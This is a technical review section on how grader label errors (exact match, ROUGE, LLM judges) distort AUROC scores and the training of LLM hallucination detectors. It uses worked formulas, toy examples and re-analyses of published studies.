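Label errors therefore multiply a detector's margin over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) by p₁ + p₀ − 1, which is 0.63 in the worked audit. There, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.69, and a perfect detector only 0.815.

The factor is much smaller for few-shot InstructGPT, whose NQ-Open accuracy was 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgement. If exact match accepted no wrong answers, p₁ is 1 and 63% of the hallucination labels were false, so p₀ is about 0.37. A perfect detector tested on these labels would score about 0.68. For DPR, which copies its answers from passages, the same calculation gives 0.88. A reader comparing the two scores might conclude that InstructGPT's hallucinations are harder to detect, even though the detector made no mistakes on either system.

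Label errors shrink the gaps between detectors by the same factor. With a factor of 0.63, a true lead of 0.02, about the size of GURI's smallest lead over LOS-Net on TriviaQA with an open-weight model, would be measured as 0.013. Random variation between test sets stays about the same, so a researcher would need roughly 2.5 times as many answers (1/0.63²) to detect the gap equally reliably.

The formula can also be used to calculate the true AUROC from the measured one. If a detector's measured AUROC is 0.70 and the factor is 0.63, its true AUROC is 0.5 + 0.20/0.63, or about 0.82. But the audit only narrowed p₀ to between 0.58 and 0.72, so the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.85. The correction is valid only if the label errors are independent of the detector's scores.

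Santilli and colleagues prove the same result. They call p₁ and p₀ the "TPR" and "TNR", but those names usually refer to the share of right answers that the grader accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Using those shares in the formula would give a perfect detector a score of 0.72 for InstructGPT instead of 0.68. Their main text describes the measured AUROC as noisy but unbiased when errors are independent, although their proof shows that it moves towards 0.5. The order of the detectors stays unbiased, provided that p₁ + p₀ is greater than 1.

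*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each label is flipped at random with probability p, the measured AUROC is A(1 − 2p) + p. This is a simpler version of the formula above, with p₁ and p₀ both equal to 1 − p. They both equal 1 − p only when right and wrong answers are equally common.

The same rate of label errors lowers a detector's measured AUROC more when the model is accurate. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and the grader mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It then labels nine right and nine wrong answers as hallucinations, so p₀ is 0.5. It labels 81 right answers and one wrong one as correct, so p₁ is 0.99. The factor is 0.49, not the 0.8 that the simpler version gives, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.65 instead of 0.74.

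### Errors related to the scores

String-matching errors are rarely independent of a detector's scores, because the wording of an answer affects both. Length is the clearest example.

Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. A detector flags every long answer. Since long answers are no more likely to be wrong than short ones, its true AUROC is 0.5.

Now suppose strict exact match rejects every long right answer and makes no other mistakes. It labels the 25 short right answers correct and the other 75 answers hallucinated, 50 of which are long. In two-thirds of the pairs, the answer labeled hallucinated is long and the one labeled correct is short, so the detector's ranking agrees with the labels. In the remaining third, both answers are short and the tie counts as half. The measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83.

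Suppose instead that inclusion match accepts every right answer and also 10 of the 25 long wrong answers, because the reference happens to appear in them. Of the 60 answers labelled correct, 35 (58%) are long, compared with 15 (38%) of the 40 labelled hallucinated. Flagging long answers now has a measured AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

The table adds two detectors that ignore length, one with a true AUROC of 0.80 and one that is perfect.

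| Grader | Flags long answers | True AUROC of 0.80 | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Strict exact match | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Inclusion match | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Under strict exact match, the useless detector ties with the perfect one and easily beats the good one. Testing on more answers would not help, because the same errors would recur in the same proportions.

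Santilli and colleagues show that a detector's measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to accept wrong answers that the detector rates as unlikely to be hallucinations, or to reject right answers that the detector rates as likely hallucinations. The opposite pattern makes the AUROC too low. The size of the distortion differs between detectors, so it can change their ranking.

### Why detectors respond to length and wording

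Some detectors' scores depend on answer length by construction. Sequence probability, for example, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12, so the longer answer looks far more suspicious even though its tokens are equally probable. Averaging the log-probabilities, as perplexity does, removes this direct effect.

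Other detectors pick up length indirectly. *The Illusion of Progress* reports correlations between several detectors' scores and answer length for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The correlations for EigenScore, the detector from the INSIDE paper, are 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and those for semantic entropy are 0.44 and 0.63. Perplexity has a correlation of 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so a grader that rejects long answers could raise perplexity's measured performance on one model and lower it on the other.

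Asking for short answers reduces the variation in length, but other features of the wording can still affect both the detector's score and the label. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could raise a detector's hallucination score and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. Rare wording could have the same effect under strict exact match, even in answers of only a few words. For example, exact match rejected "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew", an unusual way to name Kate Mulgrew, and a model probably gives that wording a low probability. A detector based on token probabilities would then get credit for flagging a right answer. Questions about obscure people may cause a similar problem, since these people tend to have fewer listed aliases and models tend to be less confident about them.

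Goldshtein and colleagues' open-weight models always generated exactly 100 tokens, so total length can't have distorted those scores. But the real answers ended at different points, and a detector that receives token identities might pick up the end marker.

### Changing only the grader

To find out whether such distortions occur in practice, Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and detectors fixed and changed only the grader. They tested eight detection methods on three closed-book datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and on SQuAD with its passages supplied. The answers came from Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B, all prompted to reply in one brief but complete sentence. The seven graders included rules based on word overlap or embedding similarity, and language models used as judges. They did not include strict exact match, which would have rejected nearly every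 full-sentence answer.

The ranking of the detectors changed with the grader. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most. Two baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as real detectors under most of the overlap and embedding rules, but came last when language models did the grading. The same pattern appears in the toy case above, where a rule that rejects long answers makes length look like a sign of hallucination.

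To check the graders, four people rated each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each of the closed-book datasets. The two language-model graders agreed best with the human ratings: Qwen2.5-72B with a grading prompt, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1 came next. These three graders also ranked the detectors more consistently than the others.

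The raters compared each answer only with the reference, so their verdicts can't reveal errors caused by wrong or outdated references.

ROUGE-L recall is the closest measure to inclusion match that this study tested, since both ignore extra words. Strict exact match penalizes long answers even more than the F1 rules that did badly, so it should distort detectors' measured scores at least as much when models answer in sentences.

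The errors of ROUGE-L recall can depend on the answer's length, although Santilli and colleagues describe the metric as independent of length. Long wrong answers are more likely to match the reference by accident, both under ROUGE-L recall and under inclusion match. These errors would lower the measured scores of detectors that rate long answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

Language-model judges can also share biases with a detector. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector could inflate the detector's score. An answer's vocabulary or style might also influence both the judge and a detector that relies on the model's stated confidence.

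### ROUGE compared with a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* measures how much word-overlap labels distort detectors' scores. It tests several detectors on ROUGE-L labels, with a cut-off of 0.3, and again on labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The table shows AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
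|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |

When ROUGE labels Mistral's NQ-Open answers, length ranks first among these detectors and semantic entropy fifth. The two swap places when the judge labels the answers. The paper also introduces eRank, a possible new detector that measures how spread out the model's internal representations are. It scored 0.925 with ROUGE labels, which would have looked like a major advance, but the paper reports it as a negative result because the score did not hold up with the judge's labels.

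ROUGE's errors must be related to what these detectors respond to, because independent errors can't explain scores this high. ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%. If we treat the judge as right and assume that ROUGE accepted no wrong answers, p₀ is 61.0/92.2, or 0.66. Independent errors would then limit any detector's measured score under ROUGE to 0.83, and any wrong answers that ROUGE accepted would lower this limit. Five of the six detectors in the table score above 0.83. On TriviaQA, the limit for Mistral is 0.75, and answer length scores 0.93.

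Not every detector's score dropped, although the paper concludes that performance fell steeply across all methods. For Llama, perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy all scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. On TriviaQA, perplexity rose from 0.73 to 0.79. Ordinary noise in ROUGE's labels lowered these detectors' scores more than any shared bias raised them.

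The paper's most prominent figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584. That is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives a drop of 31%. The final conference version has the same figures as the preprint. Another table in the paper uses the usual calculation, so Llama's average drop for EigenScore appears as 11.4% in one place and 10.0% in another. Either percentage is hard to interpret because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, not zero. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

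The perplexity result may have a further problem. None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, although several detectors perform close to chance. Perplexity also tends to fall as Mistral's answers get longer, so labels that reject long answers should have lowered its AUROC. The paper may have reversed a detector's scores whenever this gave a higher AUROC. If so, 0.852 is the score for treating low perplexity as suspicious, and the direction may differ between the ROUGE and judge columns. The table still shows that the choice of labels matters, but the drop for perplexity may compare two opposite uses of the detector.

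Adding five solved examples to the prompt, which showed the expected answer format, made the two graders agree better. For Llama, this removed most of the distortion, and each detector's average AUROC in the table then differed by at most about 0.03 between graders. The gaps stayed large for Mistral, where answer length, used as a detector, had an average AUROC of 0.87 under ROUGE but 0.69 under the judge.

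### Length as a real sign of error

In the toy case, length was unrelated to correctness. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer, even by the judge's labels. With solved examples in the prompt, length alone reached an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Averaging the lengths of ten sampled answers raised this to 0.72 and 0.71. For Mistral, only semantic entropy did better, at 0.73. For Llama, perplexity (0.78), semantic entropy (0.77) and length-normalised entropy (0.76) beat all the length measures.

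A researcher therefore can't simply remove the effect of length from a detector's scores, because some of that effect is useful. How useful it is depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, the median length of wrong answers was 46, compared with 16 for right ones. When it asked for a detailed and comprehensive answer, right and wrong answers had almost identical average lengths, 196.9 and 197.1, so a detector could no longer use length to tell them apart.

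The judge also accepted fewer answers when the prompt asked for detail, 60.4% compared with 69.7%. *The Illusion of Progress* takes this as evidence that writing more causes hallucination, which is plausible because each extra claim could be wrong. But the judge may also have been stricter with long answers, and nobody checked these labels by hand.

Ambiguous questions can produce both long answers and unreliable labels. Rewriting TriviaQA questions to be vaguer raised the median length of right answers from 16 to 28.5 and lowered the share of answers the judge accepted from 66.4% to 56.4%. Some of the rejected answers may have been reasonable replies to the new wording, because the reference answers came from the original questions. A detector that responds to length or uncertainty would score higher for flagging these answers.

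### Repeating the same answer

In a second experiment, *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the sentences in Mistral's outputs up to four times, which made the answers longer without adding any facts. With ROUGE labels, the measured AUROC rose on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
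| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating a correct answer lowers its F1 score and can change its label. Against the reference "1995", the answer "In 1995" scores 0.67. One repetition makes it four words long and lowers the score to 0.40. A second lowers it to 0.29, below the cut-off of 0.3, so the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. Strict exact match would reject even the unrepeated answer, while inclusion match would accept every version.

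The paper doesn't name the detector used in this experiment. The detector's original scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity in the main results, but its SQuAD score is 0.842, while perplexity's is 0.516. The paper also doesn't report judge-based scores for the repeated answers, so the experiment shows that AUROC under ROUGE can rise without any change in the facts, but not that AUROC under a judge would have stayed constant.

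### How far to trust the judge

The case against ROUGE depends on the judge being more accurate. People checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 with the judge and 0.14 with ROUGE. An appendix to *The Illusion of Progress* describes these answers as cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed.

The published figures don't fit a sample containing only disagreements. Each grader found 95.7% of the hallucinations that people identified. If the graders had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and their shares would have added up to 100%. The following counts fit all the reported statistics.

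| Grader | Answers labelled hallucinated | Of these, really hallucinated | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 3 |

By these counts, the graders gave the same label to at least 70 of the 200 answers. But the sample wasn't representative, since the judge accepted 54.5% of it and only 36% to 39% of all of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, depending on the prompt. If the researchers mostly selected answers on which the graders disagreed, ROUGE's agreement of 0.14 is lower than it would be on a random sample.

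About a quarter of the judge's hallucination labels (24 of 91) were false too. If its error rates in this sample held for the full dataset and were independent of the detectors' scores, even a perfect detector would get a measured AUROC of only about 0.85. The judge-based AUROCs are therefore probably closer to the detectors' true scores than the ROUGE-based ones, but label errors still distort them.

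### Choosing a grader to suit a detector

When the ranking of detectors depends on the grader, a researcher can pick the grader that makes a favoured detector look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this could help a detector by comparing 14 scoring methods, including simple length counts, on TriviaQA and two datasets that supply passages, CoQA and SQuAD. They counted how often each method ranked among the top three, first with an average over several language-model judges and then with whichever grader and settings suited that method best.

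| Method | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |

All but one of the 14 methods gained. Some of the gain is luck, because the best of several noisy results is nearly always better than their average. A reader of a paper that reports only one grader can't tell whether a method's advantage is real or comes from luck or bias. A researcher could also benefit unintentionally by trying several cut-offs and keeping the one whose results look most sensible.

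Details of the grading code can matter as much as the choice of rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the widely used code for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, returns zero if either text has fewer than two words. For BLEU, a measure from machine translation, this happens with fewer than four words. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words, so even an exact match can score zero, as "1995" does against the reference "1995".

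Judges also add randomness, because their verdicts can change with the prompt, the model, or a second run of the same prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, this variation gives a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than many published gaps between detectors. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than about ten judges brought little further benefit. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, such as accepting an answer that matches an outdated reference.

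To avoid approximate grading, researchers have also tested detectors on programming problems, where unit tests decide whether a solution works. The methods that did best there were different from those that did best on question answering. Unit tests can therefore show whether a detector works on code, but not how well it works on trivia.

### Checking whether errors follow the scores

The easiest check is to test answer length as a detector. If length scores much higher against string-match labels than against labels from a judge or humans, the string-match labels probably favour detectors that respond to length. Another warning sign is a detector that scores above 0.5 + (p₁ + p₀ − 1)/2, the highest score a perfect detector could get if the label errors were independent.

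An audit lets the researcher check this more directly by comparing the detector's scores for right answers that the grader rejected and right answers that it accepted. In the worked audit, annotators found 70 right answers among 200 labelled hallucinated and 196 among 200 labelled correct. If the detector scores the 70 rejected answers as more likely to be hallucinated than the 196 accepted ones, its agreement with the grader's mistakes raises the measured AUROC. This comparison works for any bias the detector and grader share, even if the researcher has not guessed its cause. The four wrong answers labelled correct are too few for a similar comparison.

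The researcher can also compute the AUROC from the human verdicts on the 400 audited answers, which doesn't require the errors to be independent. As before, each answer labelled correct gets a weight of 20 and each one labelled hallucinated gets a weight of 30. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, the 95% margin would be about ±0.05. That is too wide to separate two detectors that are 0.02 apart, but narrow enough to show that a score like the 0.93 answer length got with ROUGE labels is inflated.

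## What label errors do to a detector trained on them

Label errors in training data change the detector itself, while errors in a test set change only its measured performance.

Label errors do more damage when they follow a pattern that the detector can learn. Randomly rejecting correct answers mostly makes training less efficient, but if the grader rejects long answers, the detector learns to flag long answers whether or not they are true.

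### Errors that depend only on whether the answer is right

Let w be the chance that an answer is wrong, given everything the detector can see about it. Suppose the grader rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, and that these shares are the same for every kind of answer. The chance w′ that the answer gets a hallucination label is then

w′ = a(1 − w) + (1 − b)w = a + (1 − a − b)w

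A detector trained on these labels learns to predict w′ instead of w. As long as a + b is less than 1, w′ increases linearly with w, so both rank the answers in the same order. In principle, then, the label errors do not lower the detector's true AUROC.

In the worked audit, the grader rejected about 2,100 of 6,020 right answers and accepted about 80 of 3,980 wrong ones, so a is 0.35 and b is 0.02. This gives w′ = 0.35 + 0.63w.

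| True chance that the answer is wrong | Chance of a hallucination label |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 24% | 50% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 98% |

The detector still ranks answers correctly from least to most likely to be hallucinated, but the probabilities it assigns are too high. It assigns a 35% chance of hallucination to an answer that is certainly right. Its average prediction is 60%, although only about 40% of the answers are wrong. If a researcher flags every answer the detector scores above 50%, this will include every answer whose true chance of being a hallucination is above 24%.

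The shift can make a good detector useless at the default cut-off of 50%. If exact match accepted no wrong answers from few-shot InstructGPT on NQ-Open, it rejected about 55% of the right ones. Then w′ never falls below 0.55, so a detector with that cut-off would flag every answer, even if its AUROC were excellent. A researcher who knows a and b can undo the shift with w = (w′ − a)/(1 − a − b).

In practice the ranking also gets somewhat worse. With a slope of 0.63, a true gap of 10 points between two answers shrinks to 6.3 points in the labels. As with test sets, the researcher needs roughly 2.5 times as many answers to compensate, so 10,000 training answers with these labels are about as useful as 4,000 with clean ones. A simple probe also can't reproduce w′ exactly, because logistic regression fits a curve that runs from 0 to 1, while w′ runs from 0.35 to 0.98. The imperfect fit can change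 the order of some answers.

### Errors that depend on the answer

If a and b differ between kinds of answer, the formula still holds within each kind, but the labels can rank answers of different kinds in the wrong order. Suppose a grader accepts no wrong answers and rejects 80% of right answers written as full sentences but only 5% of short right answers. A full sentence with a 10% chance of being wrong gets a hallucination label with probability 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82. A short answer with a 60% chance of being wrong gets one with probability 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.62. A detector that fits these labels perfectly will rate the full sentence as more likely to be a hallucination than the short answer, and more training data will only make it learn this wrong order more precisely.

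Testing a detector on labels from the same grader hides the problem. In the earlier toy case, half of the 50 right and 50 wrong answers are long, and the grader's only mistake is to reject every long right one. One detector has learned to flag only the wrong answers, while another has learned to reproduce the grader's labels, so it flags every answer that is wrong or long.

| Detector | AUROC on the grader's labels | True AUROC |
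|---|---|---|
| Has learned the truth | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Has learned the grader | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A researcher who sees only the middle column would choose the worse detector.

This risk is greater for probes than for simple probability scores. A probability score may share a bias with the grader by accident, but a probe is trained to use anything in thousands of activation values that predicts the label. If the activations record how long or how formal an answer is, and the grader's mistakes depend on length or formality, the probe can learn to rely on those features.

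### Predicting the label from the question

Exact-match grading rejects correct answers to some kinds of questions more often than others, so a probe can also learn to predict grading errors from the question. Suppose 20 of 100 questions ask for lists. The model gets 70% of both kinds right, but the grader rejects 60% of right answers to list questions and 10% of right answers to the others. List questions then get hallucination labels 72% of the time and the others 37%. A probe that only recognises list questions has an AUROC of 0.61 when measured against these labels, but 0.5 against correct labels. In TriviaQA, questions with numerical answers could have a similar effect, since their references have no aliases.

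Probes find a lot of information in the question. Orgad and colleagues trained one on the last token of the prompt, before the model had started its answer. On closed-book TriviaQA, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral-7b-instruct, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the finished answer. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the answer probe did better, with 0.81 compared with 0.77 for the prompt probe.

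Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's activations reflect its general ability to answer the question. That is plausible, because a model probably processes a familiar subject differently from an obscure one. But the type of question also predicts the label, because some types are harder and the grader makes more errors on some than on others. The AUROC alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

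Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested more directly which part of the text a probe relies on, using 12 models and questions from PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They blocked the flow of information from the question's key words while the model processed an answer, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same for the others, which they call answer-anchored. For answer-anchored answers, the prediction also hardly changed when they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer.

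A probe that gives the same output without the question can't be relying on whether the answer fits the question. Luo and colleagues conclude that the answer itself contains evidence of whether it is true. Answers in these answer-anchored cases were less often right and more often about obscure people and things, so the probe may be detecting the vague or generic wording of a guess. It could also be detecting wording that a grader tends to reject. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they varied the information available to the probe but kept the labels fixed.

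The same doubt applies to the two detectors that Luo and colleagues built on this finding. The better one strengthens or weakens the model's attention to the question, depending on which kind of case it seems to face. For Llama-3-8B, it raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions. A method that makes fuller use of the activations should get better at predicting both whether an answer is correct and any systematic mistakes in the labels.

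### Probes trained on two kinds of label

The most direct test of whether a probe has learned its grader is to train two probes on the same answers, each with labels from a different grader, and test both on both sets of labels. Santilli and colleagues included such a pair in their comparison of graders. Both probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the answer's last token. One was trained on labels from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the other on labels from ROUGE-L recall.

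The probes were among the detectors whose ranks depended most on the grader. A probe could plausibly learn a grader's errors by training on its labels, but the changes in rank don't prove that this happened. The untrained detectors in the comparison also changed rank, and a probe's rank can change because other detectors' scores rise or fall.

For the probe trained on ROUGE-L recall, Santilli and colleagues also used a looser rule to label the training answers than the test answers, with a recall cut-off of 0.5 for training and a required recall of 1 for testing. If a score of exactly 0.5 passes, "Tim Apple" counts as correct in training when the reference is "Tim Cook", because it contains one of the two words, but counts as wrong in testing. The looser rule therefore labels more wrong answers as correct, and the probe's score under the stricter rule understates how well it learned to predict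 the labels of its own grader. The other probe had no such mismatch, because the judge that labelled its training answers also supplied one of the sets of test labels.

Adding human labels would make this design conclusive. If the probe trained on string labels outperforms the other probe when tested on string labels but does worse when tested on human labels, it has learned something about how the grader labels answers that doesn't apply to whether they are correct.

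### Deliberately spoiled labels

Researchers can also start from good labels and add errors on purpose. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* with TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers from three models. Unlike in closed-book trivia, the models received documents with each question, and annotators judged whether the documents supported the answer, not whether it was true.

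The clean labels come from a pool of 18 trained annotators. Individually, they were only about 77% accurate after training, so each answer received up to six votes. Chen and colleagues then made four sets of noisy labels:

- An LLM judge graded every answer.
- For "dissenting worker" noise, they picked annotators at random and restored all the labels on which those annotators had disagreed with the final verdict.
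- For "dissenting label" noise, they restored individual disagreeing labels at random.
- For random noise, they flipped labels without regard to the answer.

They give the noise level as 15% throughout, but report that the judge's labels were 74.9% accurate, so the judge's set probably contains about 25% errors.

The table shows results for a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned as a detector and for a few-shot judge, which is an LLM judge with three solved examples in its prompt. F1 here combines the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. It does not measure shared words.

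| Labels | Fine-tuned detector, trained on these labels and tested on clean ones: F1 | Same: accuracy | Fine-tuned detector, trained on clean labels and tested on these: F1 | Few-shot judge, tested on these labels: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| LLM judge | 0.643 | 0.701 | 0.708 | 0.929 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 0.698 | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 0.684 | 0.612 | 0.636 |
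| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 | 0.620 | 0.613 |

Noisy training labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 by a modest 0.02 to 0.03. Chen and colleagues chose the detector's cut-off to maximise F1, which would compensate for most of the shift that label noise causes in its probabilities. The remaining loss arises mainly because the detector ranks answers less accurately.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of which noise is worse. Its introduction reports that noise tied to the answers significantly harms detection, unlike random noise, but its results section reports no significant difference between the two. The F1 scores support the results section, since random flips lowered F1 as much as any other kind of noise. However, random flips did not lower accuracy, while the other three kinds lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04. With so few answers, differences of this size may be due to chance.

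The judge's labels did far more harm when used for testing. The few-shot judge scored 0.929 on labels from an LLM judge and 0.692 on human labels. The few-shot judge uses the LLM judge's prompt with three examples added, so the higher score mostly measures how well the judge agrees with itself. Even SelfCheckGPT, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, rose from 0.675 to 0.763 when the same kind of judge supplied the labels.

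The test with random flips also shows how a cut-off can move. If 15% of test labels flip at random, a detector that is 72.7% accurate should appear about 66% accurate (0.727 × 0.85 + 0.273 × 0.15). The judges' accuracies were close to what this formula predicts, but the fine-tuned detector's was only 60.5%, probably because Chen and colleagues chose its cut-off again on the noisy labels, which would have made it flag more answers.

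The small losses on TRIVIA+ are weak evidence that training on exact-match labels is safe, because none of the four kinds of noise resembles the errors exact match makes. Annotators and judges make mistakes in both directions on hard cases, while exact match errs mostly in one direction and on answers with visible features, such as full sentences, that a detector can easily learn.

The construction of TRIVIA+ gives a reason for caution about string labels. To find likely hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which their largest model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. Any common cut-off would have labelled all of those answers hallucinated, but annotators found only 35% of the answers in the set to be hallucinated. That figure also covers two other models' answers to the same questions, which the filter didn't check, so the rate for the filtered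 answers alone could be higher or lower.

### A detector that barely uses its labels

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report a much more reassuring result in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. When they randomly flipped up to half of their detector's training labels, its median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6530.

Flipping half of the labels at random removes all the information in them, so an ordinary probe trained on them would on average do no better than guessing. The detector still works because it hardly uses the labels.

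The method starts from the entropy at each token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. From answers labelled right, Villani and colleagues build a reference distribution F₀, where F₀(x) is the share of tokens with an entropy of at most x. The score of a new answer is

√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(highest entropy))

Because F₀ never falls as x rises, an answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum never gets a lower score, whichever labels are used to build F₀. The labels can only change how much the mean counts relative to the maximum. A version that builds F₀ from every answer, without using the labels, also scored 0.6531.

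Villani and colleagues suggest that users can therefore rely on LLM judges that are 80% to 90% accurate without losing performance. That is probably true for training this detector. In a separate test, they took up to half of the reference set's tokens from hallucinated answers, a one-sided error, and the score again stayed the same. But the result doesn't apply to probes, which learn to distinguish right from wrong answers entirely from the labels.

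It also doesn't cover errors in the test labels, which came from an LLM judge and stayed fixed throughout. If the judge is biased towards certain answers, that bias affects all of these AUROCs. The experiments cover eight question sets and ten models with 500 answers each. Some of the sets, such as SQuAD, supply a passage, so the result isn't purely closed-book.

### Matching without wording

Most false hallucination labels in trivia come from differences in wording. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) shows which false labels remain when wording can't cause them. In this study, a model answers questions from a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things joined by labelled relations. The model has to pick its answers from the entries in the graph it receives. An answer counts as right if it is one of the reference entries, and as hallucinated otherwise. Because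 the grading compares entries, a longer name or a full sentence can't cause a mismatch.

As in NQ-Open, an incomplete reference list can still cause true answers to be labeled as hallucinations, for example when annotators list only a politician's current office and the model also returns an earlier one. A detector trained on many such labels could learn which kinds of true answer annotators tend to leave out.

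The results are consistent with this possibility but don't establish it. On WebQSP, a set of real search queries, the trained detector reached an F1 of 82.0. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge with access to the same graph, reached 59.2 at best. Of the answers the judge flagged, 85% were labelled hallucinated, but it flagged only 45% of all answers with that label. It may have missed real mistakes or rightly accepted true answers that were missing from the list.

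However, training on the labels was not enough by itself. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same labels scored 63.7, below the 65.9 that flagging everything would score. Sawczyn and colleagues attribute the difference to their detector's use of the graph's structure. Having people check a sample of the answers on which the detector and the judge disagree would show how much of the detector's lead comes from better detection and how much from learning the reference list.

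### A possible leak through the choice of token

A label can also affect a probe's input. This may have happened in the study by Orgad and colleagues, whose best probe reads the activations at the answer tokens, such as "Hartford". A script has to find those tokens before the probe can be used.

For open-ended questions such as trivia, Orgad and colleagues located the answer in each output in one of two ways. If the output contained the reference answer, their script took the position of that string. Otherwise, they asked Mistral-7b-Instruct to pick out the answer. With few exceptions, whether the output contained the reference answer also determined its label, so the string search located nearly all the answers labelled right, and Mistral located nearly all those labelled wrong.

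This matters if the two methods mark different stretches of text. Suppose one output names "Hartford, Connecticut" and another wrongly names "New Haven, Connecticut". The string search marks only "Hartford", since that is the reference answer, but the language model might mark all of "New Haven, Connecticut". The last marked token would then be part of a city name when the answer is labeled right and part of a state name when it is labeled wrong. A probe on that token could use this difference to predict the label without any information about whether the answer is true.

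Orgad and colleagues prompted the extracting model up to five times, checked that its answer occurred in the output, and kept only questions for which this worked, so that failed extractions could not reveal which answers were wrong. This removes one leak but doesn't make the two methods mark text in the same way. Nearly all the discarded outputs must also have been ones labelled wrong, because the string search can't fail on an output that contains the reference.

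The leak is inferred from the procedure, and no experiment in the paper measures it. Some of the paper's results suggest that the leak can't explain all of the answer tokens' advantage.

| Dataset and model | Probe on the last token | Probe on the answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Winobias, Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.82 | 0.92 |
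| Winobias, Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.86 | 0.93 |

For datasets with a fixed set of answers, such as Winobias, Orgad and colleagues located the answers with rules instead of a language model, so the script presumably treated right and wrong answers the same way. Using the answer tokens still improved detection by 0.07 to 0.10. On TriviaQA, where the leak is possible, the gain was large for one model and small for the other.

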